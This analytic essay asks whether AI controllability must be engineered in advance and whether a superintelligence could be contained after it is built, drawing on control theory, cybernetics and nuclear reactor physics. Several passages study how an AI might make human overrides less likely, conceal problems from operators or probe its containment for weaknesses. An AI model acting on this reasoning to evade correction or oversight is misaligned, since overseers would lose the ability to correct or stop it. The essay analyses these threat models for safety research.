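# Is controllability engineered, and could a superintelligence be contained after it is built?

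## The two claims and the terms they use

One argument about controlling advanced artificial intelligence (AI) starts from the nuclear reactor. A chain reaction, in which each splitting atom can set off others, can run a power station or wreck it. Operators can control the reaction only because someone arranged for that before it began, and nobody can add that arrangement during an explosion. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, let the reaction grow for 28 minutes and then shut it down. In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the AI-risk researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares credit the good outcome to Fermi working out the rules in advance. They write that if an effect he didn't know about had sped up the reaction, it could have outrun any human attempt to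 throw in emergency cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons.

The intuition yields two claims about AI. The first is that a powerful system is controllable only because people designed constraints into it or around it. The second, which is meant to follow from the first, is that if a superintelligence turned out badly, trying to contain it after it existed would fail. A superintelligence is an AI system, so far hypothetical, that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, including planning and persuasion. A chess program is not a superintelligence, however well it plays, because it only plays chess. A system is controllable if someone can steer it to a chosen state with the inputs, information and time available. An engineered constraint is anything designers add or choose to keep a system within limits, whether outside the system, like a switch, or inside it, like a disposition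 produced by training.

### The argument in four steps

Written out, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Controllability comes from engineered constraints.
2. A superintelligence that developers built with today's methods would lack constraints that hold at its level.
3. Once such a system existed, it could prevent people from imposing new ones.
4. So containment after creation would be ineffective.

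This argument is a reconstruction from several writers. None of them sets it out this way, and they claim less than the list contains.

Premise 1 has the fewest outright defenders. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, comes close to defending it in the *Executive summary* of Keep the Future Human (2025). He thinks very capable AI tools can stay under human control as long as developers engineer them to be more controllable as they become more capable. But his claim is about tools, which he defines as systems that do not combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a more general account, in which human intervention works only when the people responsible have enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable way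 to stop the activity. Neither work rules out that some control might come from a source nobody engineered.

Premise 2 has more direct support. Aguirre calls superhuman general-purpose AI "inherently uncontrollable", arguing that people could neither understand nor predict it. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, concede that designers with enough knowledge could choose a great deal about how an AI thinks, whereas nobody can choose the physics of a reactor. They add that nobody is anywhere near knowing that much. The words "today's methods" therefore matter. Aguirre's later essay, *Control Inversion* (2025), leaves open a theoretical route to control through formally verified systems, whose properties have been proved mathematically and whose capability developers would expand gradually. He thinks this would take a near-complete reversal of current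 practice. If that route exists, "inherently" was too strong a word.

Premise 3 is about ability, but much of the reasoning behind it concerns motive. *The Veto Variable* (2026) starts from an agent with a settled goal and a human who can override it. If the goal does not depend on the human's survival or welfare, and the agent sees no corrective value in being overridden, then anything that makes an override less likely helps the agent reach its goal, almost regardless of what the goal is. The paper traces this idea to Steve Omohundro's work on self-protection and Nick Bostrom's on goal-content integrity, an agent's reason to keep its present goals from changing. Its newer point is that concern for human welfare does not remove the incentive. An agent can make people less likely to use the override without hurting anyone, and in the limiting case the veto still exists formally but no one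 can exercise it.

None of that establishes that the agent would succeed. Aguirre has a second reason for expecting late constraints to fail, which doesn't depend on the machine scheming. In *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025), for AI Frontiers, he writes that any guardrails would be effectively gone once artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches top humans in autonomy, breadth and intelligence together) is widely released, whether deliberately or through a breach. A system can exist for months inside a laboratory before its release, so this version of the premise leaves time when it might still be corrected.

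### Why the first premise is not enough

Premise 1 can be true of a system while the conclusion is false of it, because a constraint that somebody has to engineer can be engineered after the system exists. Rivers flooded their valleys for thousands of years before anyone built a levee, and whatever control people now have over such a river comes from engineering done after the river formed. People sometimes move straight from premise 1 to the conclusion, as if the engineering had to come first.

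The argument still has a gap after premise 2 is added, because the river also lacked adequate constraints at the start. Unlike the river, a superintelligence could perhaps interfere with the people building its constraints, and the argument assumes this in premise 3.

Premise 3 is not enough without premise 2 either. If a space probe's radio receiver fails, no one can send it new instructions, but it will stay on course if engineers programmed the course correctly before launch. Similarly, a superintelligence that could block every new constraint would pose no containment problem if its existing constraints were good enough.

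Premise 1 supplies the step from "no engineered constraint holds" to "people cannot control it". Without that premise, people might still be able to control a superintelligence by luck or because of some intrinsic property, meaning a feature it has regardless of what people arrange around it. For example, such a property might slow it down enough for its operators to keep up.

Even if all the premises hold, they don't show that a system that could prevent new constraints would do so. It might not want to, or its designers might have made it corrigible, which Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) points out that a corrigible superintelligence would be accepting constraints it could overcome. An unqualified prediction of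 failure from premise 3 therefore requires a motive as well as the ability, and *The Veto Variable* supplies the motive only for agents that meet its conditions.

### Cannot work, or should not be relied on

How much the slide matters depends on what "ineffective" means in the conclusion. On the strong reading, containing a superintelligence after it is built cannot work. On the weak reading, it might work, but nobody should rely on it.

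The strong reading has defenders. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) that limits inherent to computing make total containment impossible in principle. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy concludes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled, taking as his case the hardest one, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. These claims concern only total containment and full control. A barrier that held nine times out of ten would provide neither, but many people would still want it. Yampolskiy replies that partial safety does not exist when the existence of humanity is at stake. Someone who rejects that reply can accept everything he writes about full control and still think containment worth building.

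The weak reading is easier to establish. Yampolskiy reports general agreement that methods which limit what a system can do are temporary measures at best, and he thinks designers probably have to shape a system's goals during design. This view is closer to the timing claim in the four-step argument than his impossibility thesis is. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) is more cautious and concerns much less capable systems. It warns that emergency kill-switches and rollbacks might not be effective against AI agents, some of which take irreversible actions. For example, a rollback restores the software but doesn't recover money an agent has already transferred.

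Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's distinction between calling a thing impossible because there is a mathematical proof from stated axioms and calling it impossible because one cannot see any way to do it. The strong reading needs something close to a proof. It is enough for the weak reading that nobody can currently see a dependable way. The "could" in premise 3 is also enough, because a possibility of resistance that no one can rule out is already a reason not to rely heavily on containment. The weak reading also suffices for a good deal of policy. For example, one can sign the Superintelligence Statement without believing that containment is impossible. The statement, which had more than 120,000 signatures according to the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 newsletter, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done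 "safely and controllably" and strong public support.

### Containment, alignment and correction

Containment means limiting what a system can affect without changing what it aims at, for example by running it on computers with no outside connection. The earlier version of Alfonseca's paper, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), lists Bostrom's methods of control and describes "boxing" as physical or informational containment. Alignment is the match between what a system aims at and what its makers or users intend.

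The forum post *Separating the “control problem” from the “alignment problem”* illustrates the distinction with a motor race whose organisers have neglected to protect bystanders. One driver wants to win but also cares about not harming them, while the other will risk harming them to win. Neither driver is contained, and only the first is aligned. A solid barrier would contain the second driver without changing his attitude.

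Correction after creation means stopping, restricting or changing an existing system after somebody has found it faulty. For example, a developer might withdraw and retrain a model after discovering that it deceives its users. Correction overlaps with containment, and cutting a running system off from the internet is both. Retraining is only correction, because it changes what the system aims at. Building a sealed laboratory before switching the system on is containment, but it doesn't correct anything.

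The difference affects how much the argument rules out. Its conclusion mentions only containment, but premise 3 covers every new engineered constraint, including a disposition instilled by retraining, so it implies that retraining would fail too. If retraining could succeed, premise 3 is false as stated, and anyone defending the conclusion needs a narrower premise, perhaps that a superintelligence could get around any external barrier.

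Writers also draw the line between control and alignment in different places. Aguirre separates the two and complains that people conflate them. Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, defines solving alignment partly as avoiding a loss of control. Yampolskiy counts shaping a system's motives as a method of control, so his claim that advanced AI is uncontrollable covers attempts to shape its motives as well as attempts to contain it.

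### Three accounts of control

The disagreement includes what "control" means. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even extensive discussions of losing control of AI do not first establish what control is. They define it as the ability to set goals that are "plausibly attainable" without being "a foregone conclusion", and the ability to then reach those goals reliably. A goal is a desired state of the world, or a set of such states. Under this definition, nobody is in control of the sunrise, because it would happen anyway, and a lottery winner who did not cheat was not in control of the draw, because no one can win reliably.

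To be in control in this sense, a person or group must meet four conditions. They must be able to set goals and change them later. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. They need enough capacity to counteract whatever disturbs their plans, which the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called requisite variety. And the aims of the parts must fit the aims of the whole. For example, an office manager who wants the building kept within two degrees of 20°C needs a thermostat that measures accurately and a heater strong enough for the weather outside.

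Aguirre asks about the machine where Chin and colleagues ask about the people. In *Control Inversion* he requires five properties for what he calls meaningful human control:

- comprehensibility, so that people can understand the system;
- goal modification, so that they can change what it pursues;
- behavioural boundaries, which set limits on what it does;
- decision override, so that they can reverse a particular choice;
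- emergency shutdown.

He argues that people could not have this level of control over a superintelligence even if it were perfectly aligned. He compares them to a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the rate of the company, so that a year of the company's business passes in about a week for the executive. Even if the staff are entirely loyal, the executive will be approving decisions about a company that has already changed.

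Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control by how a self-driving car might respond to the order "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it uses some common sense and pulls onto the shoulder at the first safe opportunity. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a restroom and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order but takes the passenger to the gym because it judges that a workout would do them good, and here, he writes, the AI is in control. He worries that both ends of the range are unsafe, since people can give foolish or malevolent orders and a machine that overrules them has taken charge.

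A system can satisfy one account of control and fail another. Suppose the passenger in the car that stops dead on the highway can understand how it works, change its destination, limit its speed, countermand any manoeuvre and switch it off. The car has all five of Aguirre's properties and is a clear case of explicit control. But the passenger wanted to stop safely, and the car stopped in the fast lane. If her orders usually turn out this way, she cannot reliably achieve her goals, and on Chin and colleagues' account she is not in control.

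Suppose the car that finds the rest stop reads her intentions correctly on every trip. She sets the goals, can change them, and gets what she wants, which satisfies Chin and colleagues' account of control. If someone sealed the car's workings so that no one could inspect them and removed its off switch, she might still get what she wants for years, but the car would fail Aguirre's test on comprehensibility and shutdown. The car that drives to the gym does worse, because she never chose the gym. Even then, Chin and colleagues would ask at what level she has lost control. If her own goal was to get fit and she was happy to leave the details to the car, she still controls the goal and has given up only a smaller decision about how to reach it.

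The four-step argument concerns steering the system itself, so its sense of control is closest to Aguirre's. According to Chin and colleagues, people might fail to contain an AI and still control the things they care about, such as the food supply. They might also lose control without any AI gaining it, as when AI-generated fake evidence swamps the courts. Inferring "humanity has lost control" from "nobody can contain it" therefore requires the further premise that the system would interfere with what people are trying to do. Aguirre holds something like this premise. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, summarises *Control Inversion* as arguing that increasingly capable systems would absorb power from people, who would end up disempowered even if the systems never killed anyone.

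## Whether controllability belongs to a system or to the arrangement around it

According to premise 1, controllability comes from constraints that people engineer. Control theory, the branch of mathematics behind autopilots and thermostats, has an exact test for whether anyone can steer a system. The result depends on where people can push on the system, which designers can often choose, and on how the system behaves when nobody is pushing, which designers may be much less able to choose.

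### Kalman's condition

The test applies to systems that obey the equation

x′ = Ax + Bu

Here x is a list of n numbers describing the system's state, such as the temperature and pressure in a boiler, and x′ is the rate at which those numbers are changing. A is a matrix, an n-by-n table of numbers, that describes how the state would change if people left the system alone. u is the list of inputs people can vary, such as valve settings, and the matrix B describes how strongly each input affects each part of the state. The system is controllable if people can move it from any state to any other in a finite time by choosing the right inputs.

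The engineer Rudolf Kalman found a simple way to check this. Sontag (1991), in *Kalman's controllability rank condition*, calls it "ubiquitous" in the analysis of linear systems (those that obey equations like the one above). To apply it, we put B, AB, A²B and so on, up to Aⁿ⁻¹B, side by side to form a single matrix. The rank of this matrix is the largest number of columns we can pick so that none is a combination of the others. The system is controllable exactly when the rank is n.

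The products with A are included because an input can also move the system in directions it doesn't push directly. Suppose an operator pushes briefly along B and then pushes back equally hard. The direct effects cancel, but between the two pushes the system's own dynamics act on the first displacement, which leaves a small displacement in the direction AB. Repeating this process gives A²B and so on, though powers of A beyond n−1 never add a new direction. If the rank is less than n, the system has modes that no input can influence, as IEEE, the engineers' professional body, describes them. A mode is a pattern of change that grows or shrinks at its own rate.

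A system with two numbers, x₁ and x₂, that grow by themselves at rates of 1 and 2 per hour has A = diag(1, 2). If B = (1, 0), the input pushes only on x₁. AB is also (1, 0), so the rank is 1, and x₂ grows more than sevenfold every hour whatever the input is. If B = (1, 1), AB is (1, 2), which is independent of B, so the rank is 2. A single input can now control both numbers, even though it always pushes equally hard on each, because they grow at different rates.

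Kalman also states that feedback, meaning inputs chosen according to the current state, can give the modes any set of growth rates if and only if the system is completely controllable. In the example with B = (1, 1), the rule u = 6x₁ − 12x₂ replaces the growth rates of 1 and 2 with decay at rates of 1 and 2.

So far this favours premise 1, because the same A was out of control with one choice of B and under control with another. But A can also limit what the engineer can achieve by choosing B. Suppose A is the identity matrix, so that x₁ and x₂ both grow at a rate of 1. Then AB equals B, and a single input never gives a rank above 1. If the input pushes on x₁ and x₂ with strengths b₁ and b₂, it cancels out of the combination b₂x₁ − b₁x₂, which grows at a rate of 1 regardless of the input. The engineer needs a second input to control both numbers, and with a thousand such numbers she would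 need a thousand inputs.

Both A and B can have natural and engineered parts. Reactor designers choose the materials that help determine A, and training shapes how an AI model behaves when nobody is correcting it. An input can also work because of something intrinsic to the system, as when people lure a bear with food although nobody designed its hunger.

A system can also fail Kalman's test harmlessly. If x₂ shrinks by itself instead of growing, it matters little that no input reaches it. Engineers call a system stabilisable if every mode that no input can reach decays by itself. This counts against premise 1 if the premise is about safety, since x₂ stays within limits without anyone constraining it. Chin and colleagues would probably not call this control, because they exclude outcomes that would happen anyway.

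Unreachable modes are more worrying when they grow, partly because they can be hard to find. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, shows that the relation between a linear system's inputs and outputs determines only the part that is both controllable and observable. A part is observable if engineers can work out its state from the measurements. If they can push or measure only x₁, every test they run will give the same result as if x₂ did not exist, and x₂ will go on growing.

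### The response deadline

Kalman's condition puts no limit on how strong the inputs can be. With unlimited strength, an operator could bring a controllable linear system back from any state as quickly as she liked. Real operators' inputs are limited by the size of their pumps and by their budgets.

The simplest case with a limit has one number to control:

x′ = ax + bu, where u lies between −U and U

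The growth rate a is positive, the target is x = 0, and b is the strength with which the input acts. This system passes Kalman's test whenever b isn't zero. However, the strongest possible push changes x at a rate of |b|U, while the system's own growth carries it away at a rate of a|x|. The push wins only if a|x| is less than |b|U, so recovery is possible only while

|x| < |b|U/a

Beyond that point, the operator can push as hard as she likes and x will still move away from the target.

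This gives a deadline. Suppose a disturbance moves the system to x₀ and nobody responds for a time t. By then x has grown to x₀eᵃᵗ. Setting this equal to |b|U/a and solving for t gives the longest delay after which the push can still succeed:

response deadline = (1/a) ln(|b|U/(a x₀))

Noticing the disturbance, deciding what to do and getting the machinery to act must all happen within this time. In the following cases, x₀ is 1.

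| Growth rate a (per hour) | Strongest push | Point of no return | Response deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 4.6 hours |
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 5.3 hours |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 14 minutes |
| 10 | 200 | 20 | 18 minutes |

When the disturbance grows ten times faster, the deadline is twenty times shorter, because the point of no return also comes at a smaller size. A stronger push makes up for little of this. Doubling the push adds about 42 minutes in the slow system and about 4 in the fast one. To have 4.6 hours in the fast system, the operator would need a push 10¹⁹ times as strong as the original. Catching the disturbance at half the size gains exactly as much time as doubling the push, and often takes fewer resources.

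Waiting until just before the deadline is also unwise. If the operator of the slow system with a push of 100 responds after 4 hours, she can bring x back to zero in about 47 minutes. If she responds after 4.6 hours, she needs more than 5 hours, and any small extra disturbance early in that period would leave her unable to bring x back.

An intrinsic property can therefore provide much of the control people have by keeping the growth rate a small, as delayed neutrons do in a reactor. The formula is only a model that treats the disturbance as a single number growing at a constant, known rate, and nobody has measured a for a superintelligence. But it gives a precise meaning to the complaint that a system is "too fast to control". Chin and colleagues make the same point with a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year and so lacks what they call temporal variety. They also distinguish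 what a system can do from what it will do, since someone may have configured a heater never to run at full power. U in the formula is therefore the push the operators will actually use.

The deadline would be less of a problem if operators could act before anything went wrong. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) uses a cow's temperature regulation to illustrate this. One centre in the cow's brain triggers extra heat production only after the blood has cooled. Nerves in the skin detect cold air and start the response earlier, so the blood may not cool at all. The paper argues that regulation that waits for an error can never be perfect, because the error is its source of information. Correcting a system after it is built is usually regulation of this kind, since it begins when somebody has found a fault. That is tolerable if the fault is still small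 when they find it, but not if the first visible error is already irreversible.

### How much information the controller needs

The deadline calculation assumes that the operator knows x exactly. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) studies the opposite case, in which the controller can push as hard as it likes but has limited information. At every step, a number is multiplied by a fixed factor and a random disturbance is added. The controller never sees the number. At each step it receives one message from a fixed list and chooses a correction based on the messages so far.

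They prove that the smallest number of possible messages that works is one more than the whole-number part of the growth factor. If the number grows eightfold each step, the controller needs nine possible messages. Three bits, the answers to three yes-or-no questions, can distinguish only eight messages, and a choice among nine carries about 3.17 bits.

To see why eight messages are too few, suppose the controller knows that the number lies somewhere in an interval of width 1. After one step, the interval is eight times as wide. A message that picks out one of eight equal parts brings the width back to 1, but the disturbance adds more uncertainty at every step, and this builds up without limit. With nine parts, each message slightly more than cancels the growth. If the disturbances have a maximum size, the uncertainty settles at nine times the width that a single disturbance adds.

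This is one version of the data-rate theorem. For linear systems with several modes, *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) gives the general form, which adds up the bits required for each growing mode. A mode that grows eightfold per step and another that grows fourfold together need 3 + 2 = 5 bits per step. Extra bits for one mode don't make up for too few for another. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that, over a noisy channel, each growing mode requires its own reliable stream of messages.

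The nine-message result assumes that the system is linear, the controller knows the growth factor, the messages arrive without errors, and the disturbances are independent and rarely very large. Kostina and colleagues handle the rare large disturbances with an emergency mode. The controller checks from time to time whether the number has left the expected interval. If it has, the controller stops correcting and searches larger and larger intervals until it finds the number. This works because nothing limits the size of the correction that follows. If the correction were capped, the number could pass the point of no return during the search. Nonlinear systems are harder. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* says that holding a nonlinear system at a point, keeping it inside a region and stabilising it from anywhere are fundamentally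 different problems, whereas one approach covers all three for linear systems. So nobody can use the result to calculate how many bits per second it would take to supervise an AI. The theorem does show that a controller with too little information fails however strong its inputs are.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

A controller may know exactly what is happening and still have no suitable response. Ashby, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), treats this as a game between a disturber, D, and a regulator, R. D chooses a row of a table. R sees the choice and then picks a column, and the letter in that cell is the outcome. This is his first example:

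| D's move | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can force the outcome a every time by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. R can also force b or c. Without the last column, R can still obtain a against 1 and 2, but not against 3, so at least two different outcomes will occur.

The general law follows by counting. If no outcome appears twice in the same column, R can use each column to obtain a given outcome against at most one disturbance. With three responses, R can therefore obtain that outcome against at most three disturbances. Twelve disturbances will then lead to at least 12/3 = 4 different outcomes, whichever responses R chooses. Ashby usually measures variety with logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction. Twelve disturbances have a variety of 3.58 bits and three responses have 1.58 bits, which leaves a minimum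 of 2 bits, or four outcomes.

Four is only a minimum. In a badly arranged table, R might be unable to do better than 12. Ashby points out that no invention can overturn the law, because it is a matter of counting. The empirical question is whether a given table describes a real situation.

He concludes that if the regulator of a very large system has a fixed capacity, there is an absolute limit to the control it can achieve, however its internal parts are rearranged. It can only choose where to use that capacity. For example, an ecologist who can't manage every aspect of an infection might concentrate on preventing outbreaks.

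### Matching only what matters

In Ashby's law, the only disturbances that matter are those that would change the outcome the regulator is protecting. A complicated system may produce few of these, so the law doesn't support the claim that people cannot control anything more complicated than they are.

In Ashby's example, a press photographer has twenty subjects who all differ in exposure and distance, so the camera needs at least twenty settings. It doesn't need settings for the subjects' professions or opinions, because these don't affect the negative. A barrier can also absorb variety without responding, as a tortoise's shell does with bites and blows. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a web page on cybernetics, adds a term for such buffering to the formula, and Ashby has an equivalent version. If each outcome occurs four times in every column of the table with 12 disturbances and three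 responses, one outcome can cover all 12 disturbances, because 12/(3 × 4) = 1. R may then be able to hold the outcome constant after all.

The other results support the same conclusion. By the data-rate theorem, stabilizing a linear system with a million shrinking modes and one mode that grows eightfold takes no more feedback than stabilizing the growing mode alone. Conant and Ashby's theorem establishes only a mapping from the system's events to the regulator's actions, and a mapping can assign the same action to a thousand different events. In their paper's summary, they say the best simple regulator must be "isomorphic with the system being regulated", but the theorem doesn't establish that stronger requirement.

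People might therefore contain a superintelligence without understanding most of what it thought, as a guard can keep a prisoner in without following his ideas about chess. I think a defender of the four-step argument has to accept this. How much it helps depends on the outcome people want to protect. Keeping humanity safe involves far more relevant disturbances than keeping one valve shut, and somebody has to work out in advance what they are. Ashby thought that if a regulator's capacity is fixed and too small for the apparent variety of the disturbances, it can succeed only by discovering that the real variety is lower.

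### Disturbances that plan

A superintelligence might look for weaknesses in its containment, whereas the gusts of wind an autopilot corrects for aren't chosen to defeat it. Suppose that one of the four outcomes left in Ashby's game is a disaster, and that three of the 12 disturbances lead to it. Disaster follows a quarter of the time if D picks at random, but every time if D is trying to cause it. R also relies on seeing D's move before replying. If D can hide the move, R has to choose a column without knowing it, and having three columns no longer reduces the variety of outcomes.

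Control is harder when it requires planning several moves ahead. Ashby imagines a water bath that is disturbed 400 times in a year, each time in one of three ways. There are 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences, but a machine with three fixed responses can deal with all of them because it can treat each disturbance separately. A chess player can't treat each move separately, since a reply that looks good now may lose the game five moves later. Ashby calls contests of this kind, such as a predator's attack on its prey, "even more complex", and leaves them to game theory.

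A planner can also make the regulator's model outdated. Conant and Ashby assume that the probabilities of the system's events stay constant or change slowly, which gives the regulator time to update its model. An opponent that studies the regulator can change its own behaviour as soon as the model becomes accurate.

When the disturbances have a maximum size, the simple nine-message controller keeps the system in bounds against every possible sequence of them, including one an enemy has chosen. Planning can still fail against an opponent that can change what the mathematics holds fixed. Such an opponent might falsify the messages, speed up the growth or weaken the operators' push. In the slow system above, with a push of 100, concealing the disturbance until it has grown from 1 to 50 cuts the time left to respond from 4.6 hours to about 42 minutes. Premise 3 is about an opponent with this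 kind of access, so whether a superintelligence would have it matters more to the argument than how complex the system is.

### Controllability as a relation

Suppose two crews look after identical copies of the slow system, each with a growth rate of 1 per hour, a strongest push of 100, and occasional disturbances of size 1. A crew has 4.6 hours to catch a disturbance before it grows too large to correct. The crew that checks every hour can therefore keep control, while a crew that checks once a day will eventually lose it, even though the systems are the same. If the hourly crew were given a system with a growth rate of 10, the deadline would shrink to 14 minutes and that crew would eventually lose control too, although nothing about the crew or its equipment had changed.

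Controllability is a relation between a system, the inputs people have, what they can observe and the time available. Chin and colleagues reach a similar view from their definition, since they hold that control is always relative to who is supposed to have it. People who call controllability an artifact and people who call it intrinsic are each partly right. A new input or a better sensor can create controllability where there was none, but a system's own dynamics determine how many inputs and how much information it requires, and how fast the response must be. Premise 1 is therefore too strong. A defensible version would be that people must engineer whatever a system's own properties don't provide, which may be a little or nearly everything.

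As with the river levees, engineers can sometimes add control later, but they may have a deadline. In the earlier system, x₂ grows at a rate of 2 per hour and no input reaches it. Engineers can add an input that pushes on x₂ with a strength of up to 100, but that is too weak to stop the growth once x₂ passes 50. If x₂ starts at 1, they have just under two hours to fit the input.

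## What makes a nuclear reactor controllable

A nuclear reactor is a good test of premise 1, because physicists have measured how fast a chain reaction grows and how strongly operators can counteract that growth. A reactor stays within limits partly because of the properties of uranium and partly because of how engineers designed the rods, the fuel and the cooling water.

### The chain reaction

When a nucleus of uranium-235 absorbs a neutron, it usually splits. This splitting, called fission, releases heat and two or three new neutrons. Some of these neutrons escape from the reactor, others hit atoms that absorb them without splitting, and the rest cause more fissions.

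The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. If k is 0.9, a thousand fissions lead to 900, those lead to 810, and the reaction dies away. If k is exactly 1, the power holds steady. Engineers call this state critical, and it is a reactor's normal working condition. If k is above 1, the power grows.

The value of k depends on how people arrange the uranium. Slow neutrons are much better than fast ones at splitting uranium-235, so most reactors contain a moderator, a material such as water or graphite whose atoms slow neutrons through collisions. Control rods contain a material such as boron or cadmium that absorbs neutrons. Pushing the rods in lowers k, and pulling them out raises it. In an emergency, an operator or an automatic system drives the rods in as fast as possible, which engineers call a scram.

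To raise the power, operators have to pull the rods out until k is slightly above 1, wait while the reaction grows, and then bring k back to 1. Whether they can do this depends on how fast the reaction grows.

### Delayed neutrons

Suppose k is 1.001 and each neutron takes 0.0001 seconds to cause the next fission. The reaction would go through 10,000 generations in a second, and the power would grow by a factor of 1.001^10,000, or about 22,000. No operator or control rod could respond in time.

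Real reactors don't behave this way at k = 1.001, because a few neutrons appear late. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)* (1993) distinguishes prompt neutrons, which appear almost at the moment of fission, from delayed neutrons, which appear later, when some fission fragments decay. About 0.65 percent of the neutrons from uranium-235 are delayed, some by less than a second and others by about a minute. The average delay is 12.5 seconds, according to the constants in nuceng.ca's *Supplement to Chapter 8 of Reactor Theory Fundamentals* (2004), a training text.

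Delayed neutrons are only about 0.65% of the total, but they can govern the whole reaction when prompt neutrons can't sustain it alone. At k = 1.001, the prompt neutrons from one fission cause 1.001 × 0.9935 = 0.9945 further fissions on average. This is below 1, so a chain of fissions that relies on prompt neutrons always dies out, and it takes a delayed neutron to start another. Each chain contains about 182 fissions on average, because 1/(1 − 0.9945) is about 182. Those fissions lead to about 182 × 0.0065 = 1.18 delayed neutrons that start new chains.

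Each delayed neutron thus replaces itself with 1.18 others, and a replacement takes 12.5 seconds on average. The power grows at a rate of 0.18/12.5, or about 0.0145 per second, and takes 69 seconds to multiply by e (about 2.7). The general formula is

growth time = (β − ρ)/(λρ)

Here β is the delayed share, 0.0065, and λ is the rate at which the fragments decay, 0.08 per second. The reactivity, ρ, measures how far k is above 1 and equals (k − 1)/k, which is 0.001 here. *Reactor Period*, a page from the same handbook, adds a term for the prompt neutrons, but with these numbers that term is only a tenth of a second.

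So when k rises from 1 to 1.001, the power rises by about 18 percent almost at once, as the prompt chains get longer, and then by about 1.5 percent a second. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Reactor Kinetics* (1993) says that delayed neutrons make it possible to control how fast a reactor's power changes.

This protection weakens as k rises. At a reactivity of 0.003, the formula gives a growth time of 15 seconds, and at 0.005 it gives less than 4 seconds. The real times are shorter because the formula uses one average delay, and the neutrons with the longest delays contribute little when the power grows quickly. When the reactivity reaches β, prompt neutrons alone can sustain the reaction, and the reactor is prompt critical. At a reactivity of 0.0075, which is 0.001 past that point, the power again grows about 22,000-fold in a second. According to nuceng.ca, operation with an excess approaching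 β "cannot be allowed".

Delayed neutrons are an intrinsic property of the fuel, and engineers cannot add them to a fuel that has none. Designers do affect how much protection they give, both by choosing the fuel and by building the reactor so that k stays inside the narrow band where the delay still helps. The delayed share for plutonium-239 is only about a third as large as for uranium-235. At k = 1.001, which is within the band, delayed neutrons cut the growth rate from 10 per second to 0.0145 per second, so rods that take several seconds to move are fast enough.

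### Chicago Pile-1

Fermi's team had very little of what people now expect around a reactor. Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement to If Anyone Builds It describes the pile as a stack of about 45,000 graphite blocks and 46 tonnes of uranium metal and oxide under the stands of a university sports ground. The pile had no concrete containment building, and one of its control rods was a wooden plank with a sheet of cadmium nailed to it.

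On 2 December 1942, Fermi ordered the control rod pulled out another twelve inches and predicted that the radioactivity would now climb without levelling off. It did, doubling about every two minutes for 28 minutes. After these fourteen doublings, the pile was roughly 16,000 times as active as it had been at the start.

k was 1.0006, less than a tenth of the way from critical to prompt critical. At that k, the formula with a single average delay predicts a doubling every 85 seconds, which only roughly matches the reported two minutes. Either rate is slow enough for a person to control the reactor by hand with a plank. Without delayed neutrons, and with 0.0001 seconds per generation, the same 16,000-fold growth would have taken less than two seconds.

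Yudkowsky and Soares contrast Fermi's understanding with the inspections and rulebooks people usually associate with safety. The contrast is fair but incomplete. Fermi knew about prompt and delayed neutrons before he started, and he kept the reactor well below the point where the delayed neutrons would no longer have slowed the reaction enough to control it. But he didn't create the delay, and if uranium had released all its neutrons at once, the same knowledge would have led him not to withdraw the control rod at all.

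Fermi also kept the pile at low power, which avoided many complications of commercial reactors. *If Anyone Builds It* cites the Castle Bravo bomb test as a case where physicists did miss an effect. The bomb's designers expected the lithium-7 in its fuel to be inert, but it wasn't, and the explosion was three times as large as they predicted.

The supplement also describes 0.65 percent as the margin between a useful reactor and one that explodes, which is true of only some reactors. Others can exceed this margin without harm because the heat of the reaction pushes k back down.

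### Reactors that regulate themselves

No one designed the oldest known reactors. In 1972, French scientists noticed that uranium from Oklo, in Gabon, contained slightly less uranium-235 than it should have. The missing uranium-235 had undergone fission about two billion years ago, when several ore deposits there ran as reactors. Uranium-235 decays faster than the more common uranium-238, so it then made up more than 3 percent of natural uranium, compared with 0.7 percent today. In ore that rich, groundwater was a good enough moderator to bring k to 1.

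The water also limited the reaction. As the reaction heated the deposit, the water expanded or boiled away, fewer neutrons slowed down, and k fell. When the rock cooled, water seeped back and the reaction could start again. The deposits ran on and off like this for hundreds of thousands of years.

Nobody controlled Oklo, since no one could choose its power or switch it off. But the deposits stayed within limits because of where the water happened to be. Oklo is therefore a counterexample to a different version of premise 1, which says that a powerful process stays within limits only if somebody has engineered it to.

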